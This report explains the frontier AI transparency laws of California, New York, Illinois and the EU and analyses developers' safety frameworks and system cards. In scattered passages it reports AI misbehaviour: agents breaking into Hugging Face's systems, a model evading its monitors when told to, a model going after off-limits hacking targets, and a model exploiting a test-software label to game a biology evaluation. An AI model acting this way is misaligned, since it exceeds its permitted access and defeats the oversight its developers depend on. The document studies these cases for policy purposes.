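# Transparency and Responsible-Development Frameworks for AI Developers

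## The rules, who they cover and where they came from

A few companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which legislators and researchers call frontier models. The European Union and the American states of California, New York and Illinois have passed rules about the worst things these models might do, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision. The rules let developers choose most of their own precautions but require them to publish and follow a plan for managing the danger, describe each new model and how it was tested, and report serious incidents to a public authority.

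That arrangement includes two kinds of duty. A disclosure duty requires a developer to give information to the public, a state office or an auditor. A responsible-development duty requires it to take action, such as testing a model before release, guarding the model's files against theft or appointing an officer responsible for safety. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) combines the two. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, meaning its standing account of how it will identify, test for and reduce catastrophic risk. Writing and publishing the framework fall under disclosure, while implementing and complying with it fall under responsible development. The statute lists topics the framework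 must address but lets the developer decide which tests to run and which result would stop a release. Those decisions are binding because the state's attorney general can sue a large developer that departs from its own framework.

As a result, a developer that promises little has little to comply with. The order of events helps explain why California accepted this drawback.

### From voluntary reports to a vetoed bill

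The earliest frameworks were voluntary and focused on disclosure. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card, a short document published with a trained model that describes its intended uses and measured performance, including differences in performance between groups of people. The "system cards" that developers now publish with their models descend from it. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House to test models before release and report publicly on their abilities and limits. That October President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used a computing-power threshold to identify frontier models. The order is no longer in force, but most state bills still use its threshold, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), in which the Washington think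 tank CSIS compares nine frontier AI regimes and proposals.

The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 added the safety framework, but signatories that fell short faced no consequences. CSIS counts 20 companies as signatories and ranks the commitments among the lightest of the nine regimes it compared.

The same year, California state senator Scott Wiener tried to write much firmer duties into law. His bill, SB 1047, would have bound developers, auditors and the operators of large computing clusters, and included a provision for shutting a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He then asked a group of academics to work out what California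 should do instead.

### "Trust but verify"

The group responded in June 2025 with *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which endorsed no particular bill. The report started from the fact that developers know more about their models than regulators do. A developer can probe its model at every stage of training, holds test results that nobody else has, and employs many of the people who can interpret them. A regulator mostly sees what the developer chooses to show, and the report found "systemic opacity in key areas" across the industry. A legislator who writes a particular test into law with so little information may well choose the wrong one.

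The group argued from the history of the internet that early choices about a technology and its governance tend to stick, so a state that waits for better evidence is also making a choice that it may find hard to reverse. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call this an evidence dilemma, because rules that come too early may entrench bad policy and rules that come too late may leave people exposed to serious harm.

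On this reasoning, the law should itself produce evidence. The state trusts developers to publish what they do and what they find, and verifies their accounts using whistleblowers, outside evaluators and incident reports, which supply information the developers did not select. It uses both kinds of evidence to revise its thresholds and, if necessary, its rules. John Bailey reached a similar view from the free-market side in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track.

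The argument is good, but it depends on verification, and the statute that followed requires little of it. According to CSIS, a duty to retain an outside evaluator entered SB 53 in July 2025 but was gone by the final text, which only requires large developers to disclose how far they involved such evaluators. The Carnegie report is also not an independent assessment of the design, since Scott Singer was a lead writer of both that report and the 2025 one, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 report, also worked on Carnegie's.

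A less flattering explanation for the law's shape is that only rules based on companies' existing practice could pass. CSIS observes that the state bills with the heaviest duties failed, while those that mirrored what companies were already doing became law. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, openly presents SB 53 as turning voluntary commitments into law so that all the big developers face the same terms. This explanation is probably true, as is the one that legislators lacked the evidence to write detailed rules.

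### Four regimes, one template

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, followed on 19 December. The governor had already negotiated changes to it, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The changes made the act more like California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how they replaced a definition of a large developer based on computing power with a revenue test identical to California's. Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Its definitions and thresholds are similar to those in the other two laws, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes, but it also requires an independent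 audit.

The European Union reached a similar result through a law and a voluntary code. Its AI Act puts four broadly worded duties on the developers of the most powerful models but gives little detail on how to meet them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code) supplies that detail, and developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

The resemblance between these regimes is weak evidence that four governments independently found the right answer, since CSIS concludes that the regimes evolved together. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist, backed SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report and vice-chaired another of the Code's working groups. The same few companies lobbied everywhere.

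In the table, California's terms come from the enacted statute and New York's from the amending bill (New York State Assembly, 2026). The Illinois dates come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and a Wilson Sonsini client alert (2026). The European thresholds and duties come from CSIS.

| Regime | Who is covered | Main duties | Regulator | In force |
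|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; full duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a model report; report critical safety incidents; send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services takes reports; attorney general enforces | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same two tests, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general enforces | 1 January 2027 |
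| Illinois, SB 315 | Same two tests | Close to California's, plus a yearly independent audit | Attorney general | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| EU, AI Act and Code | Basic duties from 10^23 operations; full duties from 10^25, or where the AI Office designates a model | Evaluate the model; assess and reduce risk; report serious incidents; secure the model | European AI Office | 2 August 2025 |

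New York's differences from California may matter more with time. A large developer must have a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement lists the developer's owners and contacts, and the developer must renew it at least every two years. The new office can also write regulations, including further reporting requirements, without new legislation. California's Department of Technology reviews the key definitions in that state's law every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

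### Who crosses the line

Coverage in the three states depends on computing power and revenue. Under SB 53, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to and intends to use that much computing power. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer whose gross revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

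Take a model whose initial training run used 8×10^25 operations. That falls short of the line. The developer then spends another 3×10^25 on fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model for use. California counts both, along with any reinforcement learning or other material modification:

8×10^25 + 3×10^25 = 11×10^25 = 1.1×10^26

The model is therefore a frontier model, and its developer's duties depend on revenue. If the company took in $300 million last year and has no affiliates, it must publish a short report with each new model (covering release date, languages, intended uses and the like), report critical safety incidents, make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. But SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so there is little to enforce most of these duties. If the company also had a parent that took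 in $400 million, the combined $700 million would make it a large frontier developer, and it would have to provide the state with a safety framework, summaries of its risk assessments and regular reports on internal use.

Counting computing power is harder when two companies share the work. Suppose one firm trains the base model with 8×10^25 operations and releases it, and a second firm fine-tunes it with another 3×10^25. The finished model seems to count as a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing power "the person has used", and neither firm has used enough alone. On a plain reading, the model exceeds the threshold but nobody is responsible for it, though a court might read the two definitions together and decide otherwise.

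The revenue test has an odder gap, because a laboratory can train an enormous model on investors' money before it sells anything. California's legislators wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but they acknowledged in the bill's findings that those companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation. Newsom's objection to the scope of SB 1047 applies at least as strongly here. The law he signed a year later eased the duties but kept the 10^26 threshold and added a revenue test, so it did not answer his objection.

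Few models appear to be over the 10^26 threshold. In the estimates that the research group Epoch AI had published by May 2026, CSIS found three (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5), and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. Developers seldom publish their computing totals, so the true count is likely higher. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models over the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 already covers all eighteen or so. The model in the example would have been well past the EU threshold before any fine-tuning.

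A fixed threshold becomes less accurate over time. More efficient training can give dangerous abilities to models below it, while ordinary growth can push unremarkable models above it. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "imperfect but necessary" and advise governments to be ready to replace the measure itself as well as the value. Europe has a more direct remedy, since the AI Office can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk.

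The kind of harm matters as well. In California and New York a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
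- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or acted in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Information that people could already find elsewhere in much the same form does not count, and neither does a fall in a company's share price. The words "a single incident" exclude harm that builds up through many small events, however large the total. The EU Code also covers large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights.

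### What could still change

California may soon stop letting developers choose their own practices. On 18 November 2026, Newsom released recommendations under which the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout development, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports. State officials could also order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model, an idea similar to one that helped make SB 1047 so contentious. The recommendations are not yet binding because the legislature would have to act first, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

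The other uncertainty is federal action. SB 53 gives way wherever federal law preempts it, and Congress can override state AI laws but has so far declined to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A White House legislative framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement followed in 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these three measures is a statute.

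The bill to watch is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It covers developers who train models above the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and the original version would have barred states from adding duties on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. After the Democrats won both houses in November, Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand and override only weaker ones. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) was published. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a Washington panel on 1 December, where a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate both doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. The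 head of a technology trade group expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

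## The safety framework a developer publishes in advance

The safety framework that SB 53 makes binding is usually a set of conditional commitments. The developer names a dangerous ability, chooses tests that would reveal it, and commits to stronger protection if a model has it. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines levels of ability for cyberattacks, and one of the company's models reached the highest level in September 2026.

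### The parts of a framework

A framework starts by naming the risks it covers. OpenAI tracks three: help with biological and chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. It tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable and severe, could not happen in the same way without frontier AI, and would be either immediate or impossible to prevent once under way. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries is far lower, so an attack that killed 500 people could count as catastrophic under the law but not as severe under OpenAI's definition. The company writes that its other safeguards address many smaller harms.

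OpenAI also uses these criteria to decide what to leave out. In 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm, and it now handles political manipulation through its usage policies. It also moved nuclear weapons to a list of topics for further research, since nobody can fully study them without classified information.

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each risk it tracks. A model that reaches High makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, while one that reaches Critical creates an unprecedented route.

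| Risk | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a threat without human intervention |
| Cyber | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
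| Self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

Developers then need tests to show when a model has crossed one of these lines. Before each covered release, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, so that refusals do not hide what it can do. For each test, the company sets an "indicative threshold" beforehand, a score suggesting that the model may have reached High or Critical. It can follow up with slower work, such as laboratory studies or probing by outside experts. OpenAI reserves a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, so no score alone determines whether a model has reached either level.

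OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the company's newest flagship model, explains where some of these scores come from. One test asks the model to troubleshoot virology experiments. OpenAI set the indicative threshold at 31%, roughly the 80th percentile score among human experts, and Astra scored 56%. The tests for the Critical level in biology have no such reference point. One asks the model to predict how readily certain bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals. OpenAI set the threshold at 0.75 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that choosing a number was difficult. Astra scored 0.42. It also missed the thresholds on the other three tests in the current set, so OpenAI concluded that it was not Critical in biology. That may well be correct, but a reader who thought 0.4 was already dangerous would see Astra's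 score as a warning.

A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Some safeguards protect against malicious users, for example by training the model to refuse, monitoring how people use it, or restricting access to trusted customers. Others protect against a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, and include limiting its internet access and requiring human approval for its actions. OpenAI describes its list as illustrative, but the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

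Whether a safeguard is required can depend on a small ambiguity in the framework's wording. OpenAI's framework requires protection against misalignment when the company uses a High cyber model internally on a large scale, but the accompanying risk description includes the phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that OpenAI relied on that phrase when critics accused it of omitting the safeguards for an earlier model.

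The framework also covers the security of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and try to train away its refusals. For High models, OpenAI requires layered defences, tightly limited access, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits. It does not specify what level of attacker these measures must stop, and a defence that stops a criminal gang may not stop a foreign intelligence service.

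At OpenAI, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership appoints the panel's members for one-year terms. The chief executive, or someone acting for the chief executive, makes the final decision and can do so without the panel. A board committee can review that decision and the board can reverse it, but no regulator or outside expert can veto it.

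The company reviews the framework at least once a year and can change any part of it. The current version includes a competitor clause, which lets the company weaken its safeguards under certain conditions if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them.

### What California and Europe require

SB 53 and the EU Code both require most of these parts. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, published a sample framework based mainly on the Code's safety and security chapter. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with both regimes, also follows the Code's structure. The European column below relies on these two documents, and the Californian column on the statute.

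| Topic | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Catastrophic risks as the statute defines them, including models that get around oversight | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| Thresholds | How the developer defines and assesses them, in tiers if it wishes | Risk tiers against which the developer assesses a model |
| Acceptable risk | How the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards before release or extensive internal use | A decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with reasons |
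| Safeguards | How it applies them in response to its assessments | Measures that bring risk down to an acceptable level |
| Security | How it protects unreleased model weights | Protection of unreleased weights and of access to them |
| Outside experts | How it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards | How it uses their input |
| Responsibility | Internal governance that ensures the developer follows its processes | Who is responsible for managing risk, including at board level |
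| Revision | Yearly review; material changes and the reasons for them public within 30 days | Yearly assessment and a process for updates |
| Readership | The public | The AI Office, with a summary for the public |

California also asks developers how they use recognised standards and how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its voluntary document, but the EU Code covers manipulation, so OpenAI had to address it in its compliance document. In a thin passage, OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory", sets no tiers, and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

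A more important difference is how the two regimes treat acceptable risk. A developer can satisfy California's wording by describing how it reviews its assessments and safeguards before a release. The Code requires it to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and justify the decision. Neither regime sets the acceptable level. A developer could state one as a probability and a severity, such as (with invented figures) less than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that its model contributes to an attack killing more than 1,000 people. OpenAI gives no such number. It writes that it considers the scale and probability of harm, reviews the risk tiers and includes "appropriate safety margins". From this, an outsider can learn which factors the company considers but not which models it would decline to release.

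### One threshold from text to action

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI committed to "halt further development" of any model at the Critical cyber level until it had specified safeguards and security controls for that level. It had not specified any at the time, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached the Critical level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it explained that it could not rule this out after tests over the previous few days and expert assessments. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent (a system that takes actions with software tools) and planned further tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations.

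The 2025 framework has no explicit rule for a model that might be Critical. OpenAI writes in its compliance document that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. This describes past practice and does not commit the company to continuing it.

OpenAI had already become more cautious because its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. Astra was not one of those agents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI paused its largest planned training run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. It also set up automated monitoring designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of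 detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

OpenAI announced in the same statement that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

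OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the Critical designation on 1 September. The most important evidence came from trials in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of real, well-protected software and told it to break in. The experts supervised for safety but offered no ideas. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra found several previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combined them into a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of an operating system within 12 hours.

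The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of its successful attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

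The first way to qualify as Critical under OpenAI's definition requires working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI could have argued against the label on the grounds that one browser and one operating system are not "many", and that Irregular's results were evidence against it. It chose the more cautious reading and applied the label, even though this brought stricter requirements. The system card gives indicative thresholds for its biology tests but none for its cyber tests, so nobody outside the company could have worked out the designation from the scores.

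OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later with its cyber functions restricted. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, and the company planned to extend access to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In tests where attackers tried to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Automated filters and other protections supplement those refusals. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks alongside tempting targets that were off-limits. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

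The system card reports that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. The company's leadership still judged the safeguards sufficient, based on an internal report that the public has seen only in summary. That decision may have been reasonable, but the framework sets no threshold for refusals or evasion that would have required a different one.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt, because the 2025 wording can be read in two ways. If the controls it introduced in August amounted to a Critical standard, work that met them could continue. If the company first had to write that standard into the framework, it should arguably have stopped all development of Astra once it believed the model was Critical.

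### Why developers keep two documents

The promise to halt appears in OpenAI's voluntary framework. The company published its compliance document separately, on 28 May 2026. OpenAI (2026) described the voluntary framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks and the new document as an application of it to specific legal obligations. Anthropic had made the same division shortly before SB 53 took effect. Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, remains voluntary and sets out what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law.

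There are practical reasons for the split. The laws define catastrophic risk in their own way and apply only above certain amounts of computing power, whereas a company may want to track different harms or include smaller models. It may also want to try a new safety practice without making every detail a legal obligation. Compliance is more complicated in Europe, where OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is responsible for following the EU Code and the subsidiary's own board oversees the risks.

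The split also determines what a regulator can enforce. SB 53 penalises a large developer that fails to comply with its "frontier AI framework", and OpenAI has designated the compliance document as that framework. California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if the company breaks a promise in that document, but this provision probably does not cover promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI publicly and falsely claimed to be following the voluntary framework, it might still violate SB 53's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

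The highest cyber tier in OpenAI's compliance document uses almost the same words as the Critical level in its voluntary framework, but it carries no commitment to halt development. Instead, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards, and the company itself decides what is acceptable. The document mainly covers models already deployed outside the company. It covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. If OpenAI had continued developing Astra in August without new controls, the attorney general would have had trouble finding a broken promise to sue over. A court might give the voluntary framework some weight, because OpenAI writes that the two documents together describe its practices, but no court has ruled on the question.

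The compliance document still contains some firm commitments that an investigator could check. OpenAI commits to test covered models before deployment, record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, encrypt unreleased weights, maintain an incident response plan and publish a log of material changes within 30 days. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because the law would prevent companies from quietly abandoning such practices when competition intensifies, but this applies only to practices a company has put in its compliance document.

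### How twelve frameworks scored

Developers other than OpenAI have also published vague frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) compared those that twelve companies had published after the Seoul summit. The team, based at the non-profit SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions.

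The researchers scored every company on every criterion, making 780 judgements in all. For each judgement, they published the supporting quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so readers can see where the score came from. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

These scores are low, though the standard is demanding. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in a field so much younger than nuclear power or aviation, so they also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies not doing what a competitor already does.

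Almost all the frameworks were weak in three areas. Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks nobody has identified yet, because they concentrate on set categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often using words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Frameworks that addressed loss of control over a model typically described open research questions instead of protective measures.

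Independent oversight was also scarce. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing significant actions like pausing development. The researchers also found that some companies weakened commitments in later versions without clear justification. They concluded that the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

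Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a documented commitment may not reflect what a company does, that they checked only whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that scoring involves subjective judgement. The scores also call for caution because some of the researchers helped write the standard they applied. The study predates OpenAI's compliance document, so its scores don't apply to the text that California can now enforce against that company.

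Astra shows that a developer's practice can differ from its published framework. OpenAI's 2025 framework specified no safeguards for a Critical model and would deserve a low mark on that point, but when such a model arrived, OpenAI delayed training runs and spent heavily on monitoring. A company with a detailed, high-scoring framework may instead ignore it under commercial pressure. An outsider needs internal records or an audit to tell these cases apart.

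### Who should choose the standard

Anthropic argues that legal standards should be flexible and lightweight so that they can change as experts reach agreement on best practice. OpenAI's experience with its own tests supports this view. It retired two tests for High cyber ability because newer models had become too good for them to be informative. It also replaced a biology test in which the model had to pick out working proteins from groups of five. The model was not supposed to know how many proteins in each group worked, but some versions of Astra inferred the number from a label in the test software containing "single_true". OpenAI discovered this by reading the model's transcripts. A legislature that had written the test into law would probably have learned of the flaw later, and would then have needed an amendment to fix it.

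This is a good argument for letting developers choose their tests, since knowledge of virology or software helps them estimate how likely an attack is. But that knowledge does not entitle them to decide how much risk of an attack the public should have to accept, especially when they profit from the release and most of the potential victims have no say in it.

Self-chosen standards also give developers an incentive to be vague. SB 53 penalises a company for breaking a promise in its framework, and a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise using general language in the compliance document and keeping specific commitments in the voluntary policy. OpenAI's two treatments of the Critical cyber level fit that pattern, though the company may simply have left out whatever the law did not require, rather than trying to limit its liability.

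A regulator could reduce the problem without choosing the tests itself by requiring each developer to state in measurable terms what risk it will accept and what it will do if a model exceeds that level. Nobody yet has a reliable way to estimate the probability of a rare AI catastrophe, so the numbers might look more precise than they are. The scores from Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance is an easier place to start. The best practices of all twelve companies combined reached 75% on governance, where the median was 20%, but only 39% on risk analysis, which includes setting a tolerance. Internal audits and an executive responsible for risk are long-established practices in other industries, and a legislature could require them without waiting for better science.

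## What developers disclose about each model and its internal use

A safety framework covers all of a developer's models, so it doesn't show whether a particular model reached a dangerous level or which safeguards that model received. That information belongs in the model report, which a developer issues when it releases the model. California and the European Union both require a model report, but developers write California's for the public and the EU's mainly for a regulator.

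### What the report contains and who receives it

Every frontier developer in California must publish a short report. The statutory text in AGORA requires it to include only the developer's website and contact details, the model's release date, languages, output types and intended uses, and any general restrictions on using the model. Large developers must also publish information about risk. The table compares this part of their report with its counterpart in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the EU Code.

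| | SB 53, large developers | EU Code, most powerful models |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | The public | The AI Office; the public gets a summary where this helps to assess or reduce risk |
| Deadline | Before or at release | By release, with a possible delay of 15 business days |
| Evidence | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | All relevant test results, the methods behind them and samples of the model's output |
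| Reasons for release | None required | Why the risk is acceptable, and what would make that reasoning fail |
| Outside evaluators | How far they took part | Their reports where available, or a justification for using none |
| Plans | None required | How the developer intends to develop the model over the next six months |

California doesn't specify how detailed a summary must be. A developer could arguably comply by writing that it tested for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, that the model stayed below every threshold, and that one outside group took part. A system card also counts as the report, and the leading companies' cards contain far more than that minimum.

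The EU Code requires developers to give the AI Office at least five inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the office asks, so that it can examine them for itself. These must be chosen at random, which prevents developers from picking flattering examples. The office receives the developer's report without redactions, except those required by national security law. It can accept a late report if it believes the developer is acting in good faith, but the developer must still explain immediately why it went ahead without the report.

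Companies that build products on someone else's model need different information, such as what the model can do and where it fails. AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) reproduces the part of the Code that covers them, which also applies to general-purpose models well below the frontier. Developers give these companies documentation and normally have 14 days to answer requests for more information. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* marks which items are for these companies and which are for regulators, who get theirs only on request. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing the documentation.

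### When a changed model needs a new report

In California, a developer must issue a new report when it releases a "substantially modified version" of a model, and it explains in its own framework how it decides which changes are substantial. The EU Code instead requires an update whenever the developer has reason to believe its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Such reasons include further training, new tools, serious incidents and better testing methods. Under the Code, developers must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, with some exceptions.

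If a developer lets a released model operate a web browser without retraining it, and this materially weakens the safety case, the EU Code requires an updated report before customers get the new feature. Under California's SB 53, a developer whose framework counts only retraining as modification would not have to publish a new report. The rules differ in the same way if a researcher discovers a dangerous ability in a model a month after release. SB 53 requires no new report because the model has not changed, even though the old report may now mislead readers.

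Developers sometimes report on smaller changes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a separate safety report on updated versions of two existing models. Anthropic edited its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 on at least three days in February. Most of the edits corrected scores or terms, but one changed a commitment about "all future models" above a certain level of ability to "all future frontier models". Anthropic said this restored the promise's original wording. Readers know about this edit because Anthropic published a list of changes. The EU Code requires such a list for an updated model report, but SB 53 does not.

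### A system card in practice

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, shows how a release decision looks from outside. The decision depends on four judgements:

- The model can help people make known chemical or biological weapons, which Anthropic calls CB-1, but not novel ones, which it calls CB-2.
- It is far from replacing Anthropic's researchers, and the company's internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development because of AI.
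- The risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model is low.
- It shows no sign of being able to develop new kinds of cyberattack, and its safeguards are about as robust as those on an earlier model.

The biological judgement relies on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks before Opus 5.5. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from it and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. This is sensible for two similar models, but a series of modest steps can add up to a large one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, quotes a later result in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, his review of the card for Anthropic's next model. Graders estimated how long expert teams would have taken to produce their AI-assisted work without AI. The estimate was 8.4 working days for Opus 5.5 and 15 for Mythos 5.2, which came out on 9 November according to TecAdmin's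 *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). No team's work scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2 but wanted to know what score would have put it above.

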